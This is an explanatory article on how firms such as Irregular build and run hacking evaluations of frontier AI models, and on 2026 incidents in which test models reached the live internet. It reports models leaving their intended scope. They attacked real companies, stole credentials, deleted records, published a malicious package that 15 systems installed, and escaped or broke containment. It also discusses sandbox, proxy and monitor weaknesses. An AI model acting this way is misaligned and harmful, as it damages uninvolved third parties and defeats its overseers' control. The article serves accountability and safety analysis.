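# Who audits the firms that test frontier AI models for hacking ability?

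## What is a hacking test of an AI model, and who runs it?

A hacking test measures how well an AI model can break into computer systems. The tester gives the model a target and some software tools, lets it work without human help, and records what it achieves. The test runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model's actions from reaching anything outside. The developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) run these tests themselves before a release and also hire outsiders to run them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all used the same small Israeli firm, Irregular. Between July and September 2026, each of the four announced that its models had reached the internet from Irregular's test environment, according to Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026).

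### Flags and ranges

The basic test is the capture-the-flag exercise, or CTF, which human security specialists also use for training. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the usual set-up. The model is given a fictional scenario and told that a piece of secret text (the "flag") is on another machine on the network. It then has to break in and retrieve the flag, using any method.

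Suppose a tester sets up a web server for an imaginary bakery. The tester deliberately writes the ordering page badly, so that anything a customer types into the order-number box goes straight to the database as a command. The database contains a flag, the string "FLAG-crumb-4471". The model gets the server's address and an instruction to find the flag. If it works out how to exploit this flaw and submits the right string, it passes. This format is appealing largely because a flag is hard to guess and easy to check, so nobody has to judge the model's reasoning.

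A cyber range applies the same idea to a whole network. The bakery now has a web server, a mail server, a manager's laptop and a payroll computer. The flag is on the payroll computer, which the web server cannot reach. The model has to break into the web server, find a password there that the manager reused, use it to read the manager's mail, learn from the mail how to get into the laptop, and get from the laptop to the payroll computer. Each step may be easy, but it is hard to string them together and recover from dead ends. The tester can score how far the model got even if it never reaches the flag.

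Real ranges are larger. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes two from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body: "The Last Ones", a 32-step intrusion into a simulated corporate network, and "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, and at that point no model had completed Cooling Tower. A newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview soon completed both, The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The ranges lacked some of a real company's defences, so these results do not translate directly into success against one.

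Hacking tests go out of date quickly. AISI began tracking hacking ability in 2023 by questioning models in chat, then moved to CTFs and later to multi-step attacks, according to its own account in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Anthropic ran its first cybersecurity evaluation in February 2025, using Cybench, a public set of 40 CTF challenges. By September 2026 OpenAI had retired its in-house CTF set because the scores were no longer informative. The replacements in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tend to use real software. One of them, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra got full marks at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried, though OpenAI suspects that memory helped. On one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw but successfully exploited a different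 published flaw that it recalled.

Irregular has gone further in the same direction. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a suite of tests in which models attack current off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. A model that succeeds may have found a way into a product in everyday use. Astra succeeded several times, finding previously unknown flaws, or "zero-days". One, in a widely used open-source database, let an attacker run commands on the server. The bakery comparison therefore fits this work less and less well. A firm that runs such tests can end up holding working attacks on real products, so its own security matters much more than it did when it held only puzzles.

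### Why test before release, and with fewer safeguards?

Developers test a new model before release because they do not yet know what it can do, and they must know that to choose its safeguards. Anthropic gives both reasons. If developers tested only after release, the public would already be exposed to any danger they found.

A model's safeguards interfere with measuring its hacking ability. A released model is usually trained to decline harmful requests, separate programs called classifiers scan for misuse and block it, and the developer monitors accounts and can ban them. Running a model with reduced safeguards means removing some of these protections for the test, though how many varies. In the Irregular tests that Anthropic reviewed in July 2026, the models ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring but kept their safety training. A more drastic option is a "helpful-only" model,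 which a developer has trained to answer any request, including harmful ones. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that running without the released product's cyber safeguards is standard for this kind of evaluation.

Figures from OpenAI show how much safeguards can hide a model's hacking ability. Under its normal protections, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration that a flaw is usable. Under Daybreak Blue, an access programme that loosens the restrictions for vetted defenders, the same model completed 92%. Anyone who tested only the ordinary version would have concluded that Astra hardly ever writes exploits, which is true of that version but greatly underestimates what an attacker could get by defeating the filters. OpenAI cautions that better prompting, longer runs or further training could bring out more ability than even the higher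 scores show.

To get this accuracy, testers have to rely almost entirely on the sandbox for protection. Anthropic acknowledges that such testing is safe only with proper containment, and says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in its 2026 incidents.

### From a score to a release decision

The results usually reach the public in a system card, the developer's report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. An outside evaluator's findings typically take up a short section of this long document. Evaluators sometimes publish fuller reports of their own, as Irregular did for Astra.

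OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for hacking ability if it can either find and build working zero-day exploits in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack against well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Irregular found that OpenAI's Astra solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also solved nine of the ten long attack scenarios in a second suite at least once, compared with six for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest tier.

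Those results alone don't fit the definition of Critical well. The evidence about hardened targets came from OpenAI's own staff, who had Astra attack a browser and an operating-system kernel without expert hints. It broke the browser after 29 hours, but that build turned out to lack some of the normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. The kernel took less than 12 hours. OpenAI rated the model Critical, a more alarming conclusion than its outside tester's results alone would have supported, though a suspicious reader would expect a seller to understate the risk.

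Because of this rating, OpenAI tightened Astra's protections against misuse, added monitoring for unauthorised actions by the model itself, and reserved some abilities for vetted users. An internal advisory group gave its recommendation based on a confidential safeguards report, and the company's leadership made the final decision that the precautions were sufficient for a public launch. Test results can also weigh against release. Anthropic made the final decision on Claude Mythos Preview, and in April 2026 it chose not to make the model generally available because of its large increase in capabilities. It instead gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive work.

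### Who does the testing?

AI developers do much of this testing themselves. Besides the browser and kernel trials, OpenAI built 22 challenges around the kinds of software that help contain a model, such as proxies that control outgoing traffic. Astra solved 10 and Sol solved one. Anthropic also runs its own evaluations, but says that outside partners provide an independent assessment and more varied environments than it could build alone.

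The UK has the best-documented government programme. The UK's AISI builds hacking tests and runs them on models from several developers. It also does work other than hacking tests, such as examining for the Astra card whether a monitor could follow the model's reasoning. The US counterpart is a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), now called CAISSI (formerly CAISI). OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) names the centre as a collaborator but describes no hacking test by it.

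The non-profits mostly test for things other than hacking. METR is best known for its "time horizon", a measure of how long a task a model can complete. In the June 2026 card for Mythos 5, Anthropic credits METR with testing on automated AI research. SecureBio tests knowledge of dangerous biology. Apollo Research, a public benefit corporation and so not strictly a non-profit, mainly studies whether models deceive their overseers. *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*, published by Globes, repeats a CNBC report that METR, Apollo and Irregular are among the few bodies able to run advanced hacking tests. METR and Apollo may well be able to, but developers mention them in their publications for other work.

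Commercial firms are harder to count, because developers do not always name them. OpenAI names Gray Swan, but that firm tests whether hidden instructions in a web page or document can hijack a model, not how well the model can hack. Four unnamed private companies tried to get past Astra's safeguards, and OpenAI used exploit-writing tasks to judge how serious any breach would be. Anthropic mentions an unnamed partner that saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files outside its environment, which Anthropic rated as a low-severity incident. Some of these unnamed companies may also sell hacking tests, but Irregular is the only outside firm that OpenAI credits in the Astra card with measuring how well the model hacks.

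### Irregular

Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded the company in 2023 as Pattern Labs. Lahav, the chief executive, had worked on AI research at IBM, and Nevo, the chief technology officer, had worked in Google's research department. They met at debating championships, according to Globes. The firm became more widely known in September 2025 under its present name, when it announced $80 million in funding led by the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Irregular (2025) said then that it had "millions in annual revenue", and CNBC later reported that it was valued at $450 million at the time of that round.

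After the incidents, investors appeared to value Irregular at more than three times what they had a year earlier. Globes reported on 23 September 2026 that the company was raising money at a valuation of $1.5 billion. Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital were leading the round, which had not closed, and Irregular did not respond to the newspaper's questions about it. The company remains small for its position. Nevo gave its headcount as 50 in September, while the data firm PitchBook had put it at about 35 a month earlier.

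Its known clients include all four developers whose models got onto the internet. It is unclear when Google and OpenAI became clients. In Globes' *Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm* (2026), Nevo said that both had done so over the past year, but Irregular's announcement of September 2025 already named OpenAI as a partner, and Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* named both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Perhaps Nevo meant a closer commercial relationship. Nevo also said that Irregular works with governments and helps train models to be safer, so the firm that measures a model may also help improve it.

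### Measuring a model, auditing a developer, auditing a tester

Nearly everything described so far is measurement. For example, Irregular runs Astra against 226 challenges and reports that it solved 86. That result describes Astra's performance, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI responded sensibly or whether Irregular ran the test well.

An audit of a developer would check the company's claims or practices against a stated standard. An auditor might ask whether OpenAI had applied its own definition of Critical correctly and put in place the safeguards that the rating requires. The closest thing OpenAI describes is a "methodology review". Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and alter, OpenAI retrained them internally to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI asked outside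 reviewers to examine its methods and results over several weeks. It adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. The review was useful, but the reviewers were giving advice that OpenAI was free to decline.

An audit of a tester examines the firm that built the test. It checks whether the test network is really cut off from the internet, whether anyone watches the logs while the model works, and whether the model could find the flag without hacking. It also checks which employees can use the unreleased model or read the zero-days it finds. The model's scores don't show any of this. A firm could measure a model's ability accurately while using an insecure sandbox, or it could secure the sandbox and still run a worthless test.

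In the Astra card, which OpenAI published in September 2026 after the first incidents had become public, OpenAI wrote that Irregular "reported conducting evaluations in sandboxed environments without public internet access". This is the tester's own account, and confirming it independently would be a job for an auditor of testers.

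## How does a testing firm build and run a test?

The fullest public account of a single hacking test is Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which the firm wrote after models had used the test's open internet connection to attack real organisations. The test measures whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company break into a live production database. The model has to survey the company's systems, find and use private keys, learn its way around, copy the data out and try to avoid detection. Irregular does not name the test's suite, but describes it in almost the same words used for CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios, nine of which OpenAI's Astra completed at least once.

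### From a threat to a simulated company

According to Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites*, a three-part guide from 2024, designers should first ask what decision the result will inform, such as whether a model is safe enough to release. They then choose a threat model, meaning a broad kind of danger, such as people with no security training building attack tools with an AI model's help. A risk scenario makes the danger specific. In one of Irregular's examples, a talented developer who wants money uses a model to write ransomware and sells it to criminals. The designers use the scenario to work out which skills matter most to the attacker and how good a model would have to be at them before the threat became serious.

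Irregular says its staff and its partners had both identified the malicious employee as an important risk, so both seem to have helped choose the threat. The firm also advises agreeing on the danger threshold before building anything, because a dispute over the design does less damage than a dispute over what the results mean. In practice, the developer sets the threshold that decides whether a model is released. OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, and Irregular's difficulty tiers are a separate scale.

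Next, the testing firm invents a company. *CyScenarioBench* describes how Irregular's engineers start from real intrusions and work out what the attackers decided at each point and what limited them. The engineers turn this into an attack tree, a diagram of the routes to a goal in which each step lists what the attacker must already have. If the goal is the production database, one route might use a private key that someone left in a code repository, which requires access to the repository. Another might involve tricking an employee into sharing a password, which requires a believable story.

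The engineers then build a new network to fit the tree, with working operating systems, login pages, an internal wiki, neglected old machines and monitoring tools that react to an intruder. Simulated employees answer messages, and some are warier than others. In some scenarios, the model has to find a password in a recorded meeting. Irregular concedes that the result is still somewhat artificial.

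The test also needs a known solution. Irregular asks designers to be confident that no easier solution exists, because otherwise nobody can say how much skill a success required. Irregular also describes optional features such as false trails, which make a task harder, and randomised details, which help show whether a model worked out the solution or remembered it. Finally, it recommends estimating how soon the suite will become too easy for models.

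Irregular controls nearly everything at this stage, down to the imaginary company's name. Its engineers normally check that the name doesn't match a real business or website, but for the malicious-employee test they missed a little-known domain that matched.

### Whose prompt, whose harness, whose logs?

It is less clear who is in control once a client's model enters the network. The contracts are not public, so the best evidence about who does what comes from the companies' own accounts of the incidents.

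Irregular and Anthropic both seem to have contributed to the prompt in the malicious-employee test. Irregular chose the target's name, and says the model's instructions included that name and the target's internal addresses. Anthropic describes the prompt as its own, and says it told Claude that the environment was a simulation without internet access. Anthropic was therefore describing a network that Irregular had built, and the description was wrong.

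The harness, the software that gives the model its tools and records what it does, varies from test to test. In its *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier OpenAI model, Irregular used OpenAI's own coding agent, Codex CLI, with web search turned on and up to 1,000 tool calls (actions such as running a command) in each run. It compared the model with two older ones, but ran those with its in-house harness, Irregular Agent. That makes the comparison harder to interpret, because a better harness can raise a model's score even if the model itself is no better.

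Who runs the test also seems to depend on the client. Anthropic says that its partner built the affected tests and that Anthropic regularly runs them before a release. It had the transcripts and found the first incidents by searching them. OpenAI (2026) wrote that Irregular was running the tests. OpenAI learned of the problem from Irregular on 29 July 2026, and it relied on Irregular's investigation for part of its account of what the model had done. If this reading is right, Anthropic could check Irregular's environment against its own records, while OpenAI depended more heavily on Irregular.

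The logs were not always reviewed in time. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Irregular says that there is too much data for manual review alone, but that manual review is still necessary and that it is greatly expanding it.

Irregular, as the builder, was best placed to check the network. *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the firm's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg in November that the isolation controls had not been set up for the tests and that the firm corrected this the same day. Anthropic says that neither company knew the connection was open, and attributes the error to a misunderstanding between them. Each company seems to have left the other to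 check the network, although neither has said so.

### Thousands of runs in three days

Irregular says that testing a model before release takes at least thousands of simulations, covering the new model, an older one for comparison and often others. The firm usually has about 48 to 72 hours to finish. Irregular does not say who sets this deadline, but the developer probably does, to meet a launch date.

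At this pace, a firm can't watch each run closely. Irregular, for example, has about 50 employees. If a firm that size did 5,000 runs averaging two hours each (both figures are illustrative), it would have to keep about 140 simulated companies running at once, day and night, to finish in 72 hours.

Some runs are much longer than two hours. The seven runs in which Claude attacked real systems each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and one included nearly 1,900 actions. Anthropic has not said whether those runs had a 48-hour deadline. If the longest did, somebody would have had at most 14 hours left to read it.

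Testers need to run each task several times because a model may solve it on one attempt and fail it on the next. They commonly report either the number of tasks the model solved at least once, which is relevant when an attacker can keep trying, or its average success rate, which shows how reliable it is. These scores can differ widely. For example, a model that succeeds in 20% of attempts at a task has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries.

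### What the Astra scores measured

For Astra, Irregular published both average success rates and the number of challenges solved. Besides FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench, it used a third suite, the Atomic Challenges, each of which isolates a narrow skill. This table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Suite and category | Sol | Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
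| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench, average | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic, network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic, evading detection | 51% | 52% |

The improvement on long scenarios is striking because earlier models were so bad at them. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex, the model completed no CyScenarioBench tasks, despite doing well on narrow skills. GPT-5.3-Codex did not finish a scenario either. Astra was hardly better than Sol at evading detection, so the recent gains have been uneven.

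The difficulty labels on FrontierCyber deserve some suspicion. Irregular sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, and its predictions were poor for two models. Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Irregular has worked on this problem, and its *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* mentions SOLVE, the firm's scoring system for difficulty. But a developer should be wary of basing a release threshold on whether a model solves Hard challenges.

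The zeros on Elite are ambiguous for a different reason. FrontierCyber has no planted flaws, so it departs from Irregular's own rule that a test should have a known answer. A model may fail a challenge because it lacks the skill or because the product has no flaw that anyone could exploit in that configuration. This is probably an acceptable drawback of testing on real products, but it makes a failure weaker evidence of safety than a failure on a task that a human had already solved.

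The test configuration can also change what a success means. Astra found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run its own code. Irregular had turned off the browser's content sandbox, a layer of protection that ordinary users have, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to get any further. Irregular's report explains this, but the summary in OpenAI's system card doesn't mention the disabled sandbox when it lists browsers among the products that Astra successfully attacked.

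OpenAI controls that summary. Irregular chooses the tasks, calculates the scores, and privately reports new flaws to the companies whose products it tested.

### Why realism pulls against isolation

The safest test would connect only to the developer's servers, where the model runs. Irregular argues that this is sometimes too restrictive. Real attackers use the internet, and a test without internet access may understate what they could do with the model. The developer might then release the model with safeguards that are too weak.

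The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made the same judgement in July 2026, when it deliberately gave models internet access in its cyber ranges so that they could download tools and work more like a human attacker. Some of them then took unauthorised actions on the live internet. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and has since tightened its controls on internet access, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

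The case for an internet connection depends on what the tester wants to measure. It is fairly strong for a whole campaign, which includes looking things up and fetching tools, but much weaker for a narrow skill. OpenAI tested Astra on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 869 challenges in which a model turns a known flaw into a working attack, and kept the environment offline throughout each run. This made escape harder, and OpenAI says it also helped prevent cheating. A connected model might find a published attack and copy it, so isolation can make a test more accurate as well as safer.

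Realism creates another problem, which would remain even if testers used the internet sparingly. The more convincing the simulated company is, the harder it is for a model to tell a real target from a simulated one by its appearance. Anthropic wrote of its own incidents that test networks commonly include realistic details, so a realistic target is not clear evidence that the model has left the exercise. Choosing a web address for the simulated company involves a similar tradeoff. Internet standards reserve the endings ".test" and ".example" so that nobody can register them, and a company at bakery.test could never share its address with a real one. But the address would also reveal that the company was fake, and a model that detects this may behave differently.

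There are compromises, but each has a drawback. A tester can send all traffic through a proxy that allows only approved connections, but the proxy itself may have flaws. Astra broke one of the three proxies in OpenAI's containment challenges. A tester can also let the model online while experts supervise, as OpenAI did for Astra's long trials against a browser and an operating-system kernel. Human supervision is practical for a few trials like these, but not for thousands of runs in three days.

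### Rare events and false alarms

Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Because a testing firm runs many simulations, even a rate this low could produce multiple incidents.

Suppose the incident rate is exactly 1 per 10,000 runs and a firm does 20,000 runs. Both numbers are illustrative, since Irregular gives only an upper limit on the rate and has not published its number of runs. The expected number of incidents is 20,000 × 1/10,000 = 2. The chance of no incidents is 0.9999^20,000, or about 14%, so the chance of at least one is about 86%.

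This calculation assumes the runs are independent, which is not quite true. Four of the six runs in Anthropic's first count came from the same test and hit the same organisation. When incidents cluster like this, an average of two per batch can mean that most batches have no incidents and a few have many, so 86% is probably somewhat too high. It would still be unwise to plan on having no incidents.

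Now suppose the firm has a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of clean runs, another illustrative figure. It will raise about 200 false alarms. Even if it also catches both real incidents, only about one alarm in a hundred will be real. If each alarm takes half an hour to check, the firm has about 100 hours of reading to do. Several people could share the work, but most of them would see only false alarms and could easily start to skim.

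A false-alarm rate of 1% per run would be very good. In a run of 300 turns, it allows the monitor only about one mistake in every 30,000 turns. Suspicious behaviour is hard to detect in hacking tests because the model is supposed to attack things. Anthropic later ran its ordinary misuse classifiers on the transcripts of three incidents. The classifiers flagged more than 40% of the turns in each, including many from before the model had reached the internet. Anthropic does not use them in hacking tests because they would have stopped the legitimate exercise along with the attacks.

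In a wider search of its records, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to hacking, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses. This first pass flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar severity. A machine can do this kind of sifting after a run, but it is harder while the model is still working, when the monitor has to decide quickly whether to end the run.

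The attacks were rare, but the open connection that made them dangerous was presumably there in every run of the affected tests. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a rehearsal of 100 runs would have had only a 1% chance of producing an incident, whereas a single command from inside the sandbox, requesting any public web page, would have revealed the open connection before the first run. When a test is supposed to be sealed, any traffic to a public address can also trigger an alarm, with hardly any false positives. A tester that deliberately turns on the internet gives up this simple alarm and has to judge each connection separately. I think this is the best argument for making isolation the default.

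Anthropic's first count was 6 affected runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. This rate is lower than Irregular's limit of 1 in 10,000, but the two have different denominators. Anthropic counted runs of its own models in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. Irregular counted "advanced simulations", a term it does not define, and its figure apparently covers several clients. The numerators may differ as well, since Anthropic's six runs made up only three incidents. Anthropic's first denominator was also incomplete. It later found that it had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, and the count of affected runs rose to seven.

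If Irregular's figure counts affected runs, Anthropic's seven alone imply a total of more than 70,000 advanced simulations. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the same fault affected OpenAI, Meta and Google, so the true total would have to be higher. A firm that does thousands of runs per release could plausibly have reached such a number, but Irregular has not published the total. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that in August the firm would not say whether other clients were affected.

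### What would a thief want from a testing firm?

A testing firm is an attractive target even if its sandboxes never leak. It may hold:

- Access to models that the public cannot use yet, often with reduced safeguards. The thief would probably not get the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because testers normally reach the model through the developer's servers.
- The keys that grant this access. Anyone who copies a key may be able to use the model from elsewhere until the developer notices and cancels it. Anthropic now asks its partners to keep keys outside the test environment, where the model being tested could otherwise find them.
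- Transcripts, which record step by step how a capable model attacks a network. Those from the 2026 incidents could also contain passwords and other data from real victims.
- The test scenarios and their answers. Irregular keeps CyScenarioBench private because a model that had trained on the answers would get a meaningless score. A leak could ruin months of work without anyone noticing.
- Unpatched flaws in real products, such as the database flaw that Astra found.

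Irregular says it has no evidence that anyone breached a client's systems or leaked a client's data in the 2026 incidents. But outsiders have gained access to a restricted model through another company that worked with its developer. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a small group in a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release. The group gave screenshots and a live demonstration as evidence. It had used the model regularly, though reportedly not for hacking.

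According to Fortune (2026), which also drew on Bloomberg, the group got in through a contractor of Anthropic, where one member worked. The group guessed where the model was located online, using information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup that was also a supplier.

Anthropic said it was investigating reported access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web reported that Anthropic had no evidence that the access extended beyond that environment. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, adds that Anthropic had revoked the access.

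None of these reports names the vendor or says that it evaluated models, so the case is not evidence of a breach at a testing firm. But testing firms also give employees and contractors access to unreleased models, and a similar lapse at one of them could be worse if the stolen access came with reduced safeguards.

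## What went wrong in Irregular's tests, and how did it come out?

Between January and July 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations while taking hacking tests built by Irregular. The models read private data, altered or deleted records and, in one case, published malicious software that 15 outside computers installed. Nobody at Irregular or the developers seems to have noticed until late July, when Anthropic reviewed its old transcripts.

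### What the tests had in common

In every known case, the model could reach the public internet from a test that was supposed to be sealed. Anthropic says all four of its prompts told the model it had no internet access, and OpenAI says its models were told the same. The wording of Google's and Meta's prompts is not public. *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing* (Sabin, 2026), citing an earlier Wall Street Journal story, reports that Irregular did not intend Google's model to get online either.

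The fictional target also shared its name with a real company or website in one of Anthropic's four incidents, in OpenAI's case and in Google's. Irregular says the matching name affected "a few of our customers", so it may have happened in Meta's case too.

Suppose the imaginary bakery is called Crumb and Daughters, and a real business in another country uses that name online. The model can't find a way into the simulated web server, so it tries the name as a web address and finds a working site. Because it has been told that it has no internet access, it may conclude that the site is part of the exercise. But the prompt could be wrong, and a careful human tester would stop and ask. None of Anthropic's four prompts specified which systems were in scope, so the model had no list to check the site against.

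### Anthropic's four incidents

The labels A to D come from Anthropic's September assessment and do not follow the order of events. Incident D happened first.

In Incident A, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs packages to scan them for malware. The model obtained that company's credentials and used them to get into one of its databases.

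Anthropic wrote in its July report that Mythos 5 did not know this company existed when the model uploaded the package. Choosing fictional names more carefully would not have prevented this incident, because the package could have harmed anyone who installed it.

Early in the run, the model described publishing the package on the real internet as "NOT okay" in its written reasoning. It then concluded that the internet it could see was simulated, and it continued without revisiting that conclusion. It tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency so that it could buy a phone number and register an email address. When those attempts failed, it found a free email provider. Anthropic has published the transcript, so outsiders can compare this account with what the model did. In July, the company withheld the transcripts of the other incidents to protect the victims.

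In the four runs of Incident B, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, the one whose name matched the fictional target's. In July, Anthropic called this the most serious impact it had identified. The model had extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic's September summary adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The July report did not mention any deletion. Deleting records does a different kind of harm from reading them, because the victim may not be able to get them back.

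In all four runs, the model eventually acknowledged in its reasoning that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two runs, it concluded that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Incident C involved an unreleased research model that Anthropic considers roughly as capable as Mythos 5. When the model could not reach its fictional target, it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into an application belonging to one company. It had checked whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete replica of it. It later concluded that the compromised system was real and unrelated to the exercise, and stopped.

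In July, Anthropic treated the model's decision to stop attacking as an encouraging sign. By September it was more cautious, because its researchers had re-run the model from points within the transcript. In most of the re-runs the model kept attacking, so its decision to stop was partly luck.

Incident D is the earliest known case and the least documented. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, found that it couldn't, and then broke into third parties' systems. Anthropic has not described the victims or what the model took from them. Its preliminary view is that the incident was no more severe than the other three. If the model had no way to abandon the task, the test seems to have had a second fault besides the open connection.

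### OpenAI, Meta and Google

OpenAI has given the shortest account. One of its models, which it does not name, exploited a real website that shared the fictional target's name. The model also found credentials and used them to operate the site. When OpenAI published its account on 4 August, Irregular's investigation was unfinished and had found no effect beyond the site's own data. OpenAI does not say whether the model recognised that the site was real.

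Meta's case involved Muse Spark 1.1, which it had not yet released. In a test in early July, the model exploited a vulnerability, accessed information and changed a website's database, according to EconoTimes. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reported Meta's emphasis that the model had not escaped from a sandbox or carried out a sophisticated attack. Both points may be true, but they describe how hard the break-in was, and the database's owner would probably care more that its data had been changed.

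Google's Gemini got into systems at three companies in May. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said Gemini treated all three websites as part of its test and stopped each time it found it had accessed a real company. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that the model took no information.

If this is accurate, Gemini behaved better than Anthropic's models did in Incidents A and B. However, the evidence is a company's description of its own model, with no published transcript. Anthropic's research model also stopped on its own, but only re-runs showed how easily it might have continued, and no such check of Gemini is public.

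| Case | When (2026) | Model | Known harm | Did the model stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident A | April or later | Claude Mythos 5 | Malicious package ran on 15 systems; model entered a security company's database | No |
| Incident B | April or later | Claude Opus 4.7 | User data downloaded in bulk and records deleted at one company | No, in any of four runs |
| Incident C | April or later | Unreleased Anthropic research model | Break-in at one company | Yes, after the break-in |
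| Incident D | January | Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Break-ins at third parties; details not public | Tried to abandon the task but could not |
| OpenAI | Not public | Not named | One website exploited and operated with found credentials | Not public |
| Meta | Early July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Information accessed and one website's database changed | Not public |
| Google | May | Gemini | Access to systems at three companies; reportedly no data taken | Yes, according to Google |

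The number of organisations harmed is uncertain. The developers' accounts add up to at least ten: one each for Incidents A, B and C, two or more for D, one each for OpenAI and Meta, and three for Google. But some of these are probably the same organisation, because Irregular says that models from a few of its customers attacked the same domain. If models from OpenAI, Meta and Google each attacked the company from Incident B, the total falls to seven, and there could be other overlaps. Neither total includes the owners of the other 14 systems that ran the malicious package.

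### Who knew what, and when?

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sandbox and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. This unrelated case prompted Anthropic to check whether anything similar had happened in its own tests, which led to the discovery of the problems in Irregular's tests.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Incident D takes place |
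| April | The earliest of Incidents A to C takes place |
| May | Gemini breaks into three companies |
| Early July | Meta's model breaks into a website |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face case |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts its review and halts all its hacking tests |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies Incidents A, B and C |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and contacts the victims |
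| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| Late July | Irregular notifies the other affected developers, including Google |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its first three incidents |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its case |
| 6 August | News outlets report Meta's confirmation |
| 14 August | Irregular publishes its post-mortem |
| August | Anthropic finds Incident D |
| 9 September | Anthropic publishes Incident D |
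| 18 September | The Wall Street Journal reports Google's case, and Google confirms it |

The dates for Meta's confirmation and Irregular's post-mortem come from Effort's *A Single Firm is Behind OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta Hacking Scandals* (2026). The article is hostile to Irregular, but its dates fit the other reporting.

Irregular learned of the problem from a client. Its chief executive says the firm corrected the fault in a day, and it took no more than two days to alert OpenAI after hearing from Anthropic. Irregular responded quickly but took much longer to notice the fault. Incident D shows that at least one of Irregular's tests had an open connection in January, and Meta's case shows that one did in early July. Nobody has said whether the connection was open throughout those six months or only in some tests.

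The victims did not raise the alarm either. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations on 27 July, and neither had detected the intrusion. The victims of Incident D could not have heard from Anthropic before August, about seven months after the break-in. Of the targets' defences, only PyPI's automatic removal of the package is known to have worked, and it came after 15 systems had run the package.

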